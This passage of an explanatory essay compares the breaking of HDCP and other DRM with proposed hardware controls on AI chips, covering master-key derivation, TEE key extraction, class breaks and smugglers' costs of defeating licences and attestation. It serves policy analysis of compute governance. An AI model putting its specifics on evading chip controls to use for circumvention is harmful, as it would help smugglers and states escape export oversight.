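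In the real system, *S* is a 40-by-40 table of 56-bit numbers, and each public vector consists of 20 ones and 20 zeros. Screens swap the rows and columns of the table that players use, so unlike the table in the example, it need not be symmetric. The system still has the same weakness, because every private vector is a fixed combination of others, and anyone with enough of them can recover the table by solving simultaneous equations with school algebra.

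### The warning of 2001

*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, described this attack in 2001. An attacker with 40 pairs of public and private vectors can compute the master secret in seconds on a desktop computer, provided that combinations of the 40 public vectors can produce every other valid one. In simulations, 40 random pairs met this condition in only 29.5% of trials, but 44 pairs contained a set of 40 that met it in 94% of trials, and 50 pairs did in 99.9%. Devices send their public vectors to anyone who requests them, so an attacker can check whether a collection of devices meets the condition before breaking into any of them.

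An attacker could get the 40 pairs by taking apart 40 devices or software players. A dishonest licensee could have bought them instead, because the licence let a manufacturer buy 10,000 pairs for $16,000, which works out at $64 for 40.

HDCP's designers told Crosby and colleagues that it had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a chip. That ruled out the standard methods of the time, so the designers invented their own. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure design using standard methods would have needed just under 30,000. The danger was already known, because the cryptographer Rolf Blom had published a very similar scheme in the 1980s and had recognised at once that users could pool their keys to break it.

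The flaw makes revocation useless. HDCP revokes a device by putting its public vector on a list that new discs carry, and players refuse to send video to a screen on the list. But someone who knows *S* can pick any unused public vector and compute a matching private vector. The authority cannot list all of the roughly 138 billion valid public vectors without also banning every honest device. If the authority signed each public vector, attackers could not invent new ones, but they could still eavesdrop on any connection and clone any licensed device.

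In 2001, Keith Irwin independently found the same attack as Crosby and colleagues. Niels Ferguson, a witness in Felten's lawsuit, withheld his findings because of the DMCA. His silence did little to protect HDCP, since others published a complete break that year. Intel and the licensing authority sent Crosby and colleagues helpful comments on their paper, a very different response from the letter Felten received.

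But they did not fix the system. Five years later, Felten saw no sign that the paper had changed Hollywood's plans. He wrote in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* that Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a well-known method, would have avoided the problem. He predicted that somebody would almost certainly publish the master key within a few years.

### The master key appears

On September 13, 2010, someone anonymously posted a 40-by-40 table of numbers on the text-sharing site Pastebin, with instructions for making device keys from it. Intel confirmed on September 16 that the table was the genuine HDCP master key. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, said the company was still investigating "how someone might have determined it", according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key for Blu-ray Is Real* (Mastis, 2010) reported that Intel believed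 someone had computed the key and that no insider had leaked it.

Researchers soon showed that Intel's explanation was plausible. In January 2011, Rob Johnson and two colleagues at Stony Brook University announced that they had used ordinary equipment to extract the private keys of 41 monitors without visibly damaging them, and had computed the same master secret from those keys.

At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2024, two hackers, segher and Wanda, claimed to have derived the 2010 key (CCC, *The master key*, 2024). According to their slides, *The Master Key* (segher and Wanda, 2024), they first found seven to nine key pairs in firmware updates. They needed about 40, and Apple laptops proved too hard to open. Wanda, however, had been reverse-engineering NVIDIA graphics chips and had found flaws in the protected processor that decrypted each card's HDCP key. Every card in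 the range used the same built-in secret for this decryption, so once they had that secret they could read any card's key. A colleague bought about 45 cards to supply the keys they still needed.

That gave them more than 50 pairs, enough for the calculation to succeed almost every time. They say they offered the result to WikiLeaks, which declined it, and then posted it themselves. Fourteen years later, their claim to authorship still rests on their own word. But the key was probably computed rather than leaked, because their account is detailed and fits what Intel believed at the time, and the Stony Brook experiment shows that the method works.

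NVIDIA had fixed the flaws in its next generation of chips before the hackers looked at them. The fix did not protect HDCP, because the old cards held valid keys and any 40 suitable keys expose *S*. Exposing *S* broke the protection for every manufacturer, including the makers of laptops that the hackers could not open.

### Why the market hardly noticed

Felten called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned". But in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, he expected the effect on consumers to be minor, and manufacturers kept using HDCP.

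One reason was that using the HDCP key to copy films required custom hardware, while DeCSS was a program that anyone could download, as Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* noted. Pirates could also copy more easily from the disc, where an AACS key gives access to the compressed film. Copying from the cable means capturing a huge stream of uncompressed video and compressing it again.

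Contracts and law also protected HDCP after its master key leaked. According to TechSpot, Intel said that several hundred licensees would continue to use HDCP and that it could sue anyone who sold a circumvention device. A large television maker would gain little by dropping a licence that costs almost nothing per set, and would risk a lawsuit in its biggest markets. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* pointed out that Intel's threat mattered less to small manufacturers in countries that seldom enforced copyright law. The master key also had lawful uses. *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*, from bunniestudios, presents an open-source device that uses the key commercially but is not a tool for copying films.

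Felten argued in 2006, in Princeton CITP's *HDCP*, that the encryption was meant as "a hook on which to hang lawsuits", because it let copyright owners use the DMCA against anyone who built an unlicensed screen or converter, however weak the cipher was. An engineer who had worked on several failed security systems replied that managers usually cut security budgets because they do not understand the consequences. Felten accepted that this was possible and admitted that he had no proof that the designers knew about the flaw. Either explanation fits the decision to save 20,000 gates. The legal explanation better fits what happened after 2001, when the industry knew about the flaw and kept selling licences for the same design.

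### What HDCP 2 replaced

Intel's licensing company issued the first version of HDCP 2, a different system with the same name, in October 2008, two years before the master key appeared. HDCP 2 replaced the home-made key exchange with standard encryption, including RSA, a public-key method in which knowing 40 devices' private keys does not help an attacker compute another's. It also added a distance check similar to the one proposed for AI chips. On an ordinary video cable, the screen has to answer within 7 milliseconds, which makes it harder to relay a film to a distant receiver.

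Standard ciphers did not prevent mistakes in how the devices used them. In August 2012, Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* described flaws in the new protocol that allowed an attacker to recover the key for a connection. Version 2.2 fixed them in October. Because the flaws were in the protocol and not in a master secret, a new version could repair them for new products, but devices running older versions remained vulnerable.

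Compatibility with old equipment was harder to fix. Millions of televisions supported only the original HDCP, so the new system had to let some films reach them. In 2015 the Chinese company LegendSky released a box that removed HDCP 2.2 from 4K video, and Warner Bros. and the licensing authority sued. LegendSky replied that the box converted the protection to an older version of HDCP rather than stripping it, and that the DMCA allowed this. The parties settled in May 2016.

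## Does the argument from broken DRM hold for AI chips?

Chris Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, read the CNAS proposal and a similar one from the research institute RAND, and called them "conceptually very similar" to DRM. The argument that chip controls would therefore fail as DRM did has four premises:

1. The control relies on a secret inside hardware that the opponent owns.
2. A determined owner will extract the secret from at least one chip.
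3. One extraction defeats the control on every chip.
4. Nobody can repair the damage in chips already sold.

All four premises were true of CSS. The conclusion depends on all of them, so a chip designer can defeat the argument by making any one false. The chip could still be insecure, because a control can also fail without anyone extracting a secret.

### Licences that need no secret in the chip

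Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across an AI chip. Each block controls some simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The chip's owner sends this number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
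3. The authoriser signs the number with a private key, which it never gives to anyone, and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the licence against a public key wired into its circuit, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The random numbers almost never repeat, so an old licence is useless. The chip contains no secret to extract, so the argument's first premise is false. An attacker might still alter the chip, but an altered circuit can't be posted online the way a leaked key can.

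Location checks and attestation, the controls closest to adoption, still need a private key in the chip, so the argument's premise holds for them. It fails mainly for designs that have not been built.

### What it costs to extract a key

Recent attacks on TEEs suggest that extraction can be cheap. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the TEEs in current Intel and AMD servers. It requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, when earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's system still rated as trusted. Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier but worked only on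 servers with an older type of memory (The Hacker News, 2025).

TEE.fail broke the TEE in the server's main processor, which NVIDIA's confidential computing needs, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains. It did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip, but the break let the researchers present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and pass the check while running programs with no TEE protection. An export authority that relied on such an attestation could receive a valid statement about one machine while the real work ran on another.

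Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position after the disclosure. This leaves out attacks by the owner of the building, who is the main suspect in export enforcement. The weakness also came from a compromise Intel made, dropping protections that its earlier PC version had so that its server TEEs could encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. HDCP's designers made a similar choice to save 20,000 gates.

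Some attacks don't need physical access. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attacker who could only run programs on a workstation's graphics processor and recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. That key was in ordinary memory rather than a TEE, so the attack is weak evidence about the security of confidential computing.

The best evidence against the argument from broken DRM is the Secure Enclave, the part of an iPhone that protects its keys. CNAS cited it as a success, and Rohlf agreed that it had largely held up in recent years. But he argued that people trying to bypass an export control would invest far more than anyone spends on jailbreaking iPhones, and a state could certainly afford to. The money at stake supports his argument. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backs the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000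 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. One per cent of that would pay for a $50 million laboratory. The iPhone shows that a manufacturer can keep extraction difficult for years, but not that its design would survive an attack with that budget.

Stronger physical protection exists. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called FlexHEG, in which an enclosure with sensors surrounds the AI chip, its memory and a separate secure processor. If the sensors detect a break-in, the system wipes its keys and blows microscopic fuses to disable the chip. IBM already sells small cryptographic processors in enclosures with the highest US government security rating. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off much more heat and often fail and need repair. Petrie and colleagues judge from public research that the best enclosures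 are very difficult to defeat, but they don't know whether a state could do it, or at what cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against state-level attackers as an open problem.

AI will probably make some of this work easier. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The company had already shown that the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. None of this involved opening a chip. A model can help an attacker understand firmware or interpret measurements, but someone still needs physical access to each circuit. AI should therefore reduce the effort of discovering an attack more than the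 effort of repeating a physical one, so flaws common to every chip are the greater worry. Manufacturers can search for those flaws with the same models, but they have to find hardware flaws before production starts.

### From one chip to 100,000

Rohlf's test for any on-chip control is that the cost of defeating it should "at best" grow in proportion to the number of chips. If an attack costs *F* to discover and *c* to carry out on each chip, then defeating *n* chips costs *F* + *cn*. In a class break, *c* is close to zero, so the average cost per chip falls almost to zero as the attacker acquires more chips.

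Suppose a smuggler has 100,000 chips. The figures are invented, and the second row leaves out the cost of discovery:

| Attack | Discovery | Work on each chip | Total | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class break | $10 million | almost nothing | $10 million | $100 |
| Separate attack on every chip | left out | $5,000 | $500 million | $5,000 |

Attacking every chip separately costs 50 times as much, but the smuggler might still pay. The estimate for 2024 implies that a smuggled chip is worth roughly $36,000 to $50,000, so spending $5,000 to attack it would add only 10–14% to its cost. So a control can pass Rohlf's test even if defeating it costs too little to deter smugglers. Labour might be a bigger obstacle than money. If each chip took a technician one day, 100 technicians would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to attack 100,000 chips.

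Unique keys meet the test only if the verifier expects a particular key from each chip. Many users of TEEs accept any valid key, so Chuang and colleagues could use one extracted Intel key to forge attestations for any number of machines. They also got the master key of Secret, a blockchain network, from a single machine, because every validating computer stored that key in its TEE. A location registry expects a particular key from each chip, so a smuggler who diverts 100,000 registered chips has to extract 100,000 keys to keep answering the registry's checks for all of them.

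Since TEE.fail, some blockchain projects have begun to accept only processors they know are in secure buildings. Export enforcers can't do this as easily, because they would be using the chip's key to prove where the chip is.

The proposed chip designs avoid several failures of DRM. If each chip has an independent random key, nobody can combine 40 of them into a master key, as attackers could with HDCP. FlexHEG's hardware and software would be open, so outside experts could look for weaknesses before manufacture. CSS got that scrutiny only after its design leaked, and it failed within five days. Openness helps only if the manufacturer acts on what the experts find, which did not happen with HDCP.

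Petrie puts many blocks on each chip to avoid a different weakness of CSS, which was exposed through a single badly protected player. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits next to them. This works well against physical attacks. But if all the blocks share a design, a flaw in the licence check would be a class break. A way to run programs without going through the blocks would also be a class break. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs and auditing the chip's layout.

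None of these designs has faced a serious attacker. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers 40,000 transistors tight once designers add protection against induced errors and against attackers who infer secrets from power use. Ansari also warns that FlexHEG's secure processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through that processor would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues described a FlexHEG demonstration unit being built for less than $5,000, but they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

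A stolen licence-signing key would still be a class break, because the thief could issue unlimited licences without touching a chip. Unlike HDCP's master key, which owners could compute from their devices, this key can't be computed from the chips without breaking the signature method. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten batches of 10,000, a stolen key would work on 10,000 chips instead of 100,000.

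Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, and that the more serious danger from a state is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

### Repairing chips after they are sold

AACS LA took about a hundred days to exclude the 09 F9 key from new discs, and it could not change the discs already sold. AI chips could be easier to control after sale. Petrie's licences might last a few days, so an authoriser could stop renewing a chip's licence as soon as it learned that the chip was missing. FlexHEG could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and block any chip that did not install it.

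Neither measure helps once an attacker has disabled the check, because the chip no longer needs a licence and can run without the update. Rohlf expected patching to be harder than for ordinary software because an adversary has the hardware. Updates mainly protect chips that the attacker has not yet reached. Someone with a class break would therefore try to use it on every chip before the next update, or keep a second break in reserve, as SlySoft did with its AACS key.

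Flaws in silicon are even harder to fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot update current processors to fix the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits. Petrie's main design deliberately hard-wires the public key and the circuit for ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. This is meant to stop attackers from changing them, but it also prevents the manufacturer from doing so.

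This concern became more pressing on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to those methods three days before the announcement, warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

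Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA had already specified the same alternatives in earlier guidance and would probably have done so again without a new attack. If Valsorda is right and the weakness is serious enough, an attacker could compute the authoriser's private key from the public key and license every chip that relied on such a curve. Better physical protection would not prevent this, just as it would not have prevented Stevenson's third attack on CSS.

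Petrie anticipates that cryptography could be broken, and recommends that some blocks use post-quantum signatures and others use no cryptography. In one version without cryptography, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and a licence must contain 50 of them, which the block selects at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, someone who had recorded them all would know about half the bits, and would have to guess the other 25 or so in a new licence, which would take about 2^25 guesses. A computer made that many guesses in 18 seconds to open a DVD, but the block would impose a one-second delay on each guess, so the attack would take about a year. The disadvantage is that this version puts a secret back in the chip.

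Updatable firmware would let a manufacturer replace a broken algorithm, but it would also give whoever controls the updates power over every chip. FlexHEG would accept an update only if a set number of approved parties had signed it.

### Films, computing power and hostile states

One decrypted copy of a film can serve every viewer in the world, but computing power can't be copied, so an attacker who unlocks one chip gets the use of only that chip. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it favours the chips. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what developers use to train a leading model. A control that smugglers could defeat on only 500 chips would still prevent training on that scale. However, a model trained on unlocked chips can spread as easily as a film, because it is a file.

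The control also has to be on every chip that matters. Rohlf pointed out that an adversary will otherwise choose powerful chips without it, and that China is investing heavily in making its own chips.

Data centres are easier to inspect than homes. An inspector at a declared site can see that chips are missing or that someone has broken a seal. Ansari compares this to nuclear inspections, which are meant to ensure that cheating leaves evidence, not to make it impossible. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that relies on guarding and inspecting the facility, without examining the chips in depth. These methods work only where the host government lets inspectors in. They could reveal that chips had left Malaysia, but probably not what those chips were doing in China.

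The law helped Hollywood more than it would help protect AI chips. The threat of lawsuits helped keep HDCP in use after its master key appeared, but a Chinese government laboratory has little reason to fear an American court. It also has no reason to publish its results. AACS LA could start replacing its processing key because arnezami announced it on a public forum, whereas the United States might not learn for years that a state had broken its chip controls. The same secrecy would at least keep the method from other smugglers.

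### NVIDIA's "single points of failure"

NVIDIA's main objection is that outsiders could exploit the controls. Its paper *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches and backdoors "create single points of failure" and would greatly help hackers. The paper cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip.

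The Center for AI Safety replies that the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only forbids interpreting the bill as requiring them. The Center argues more convincingly that location checks would need only a software update and could not stop a chip from working, and that companies could choose on-site audits instead.

This is a good answer for the bill, but it does not cover off-switches like Petrie's, which are meant to stop chips from working. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys, all the chips that depended on them would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and making licences last long enough to outlast a network failure. Dividing the signing power among several parties would make theft harder, but if they all had to agree, any one of them could shut the chips down by refusing to sign.
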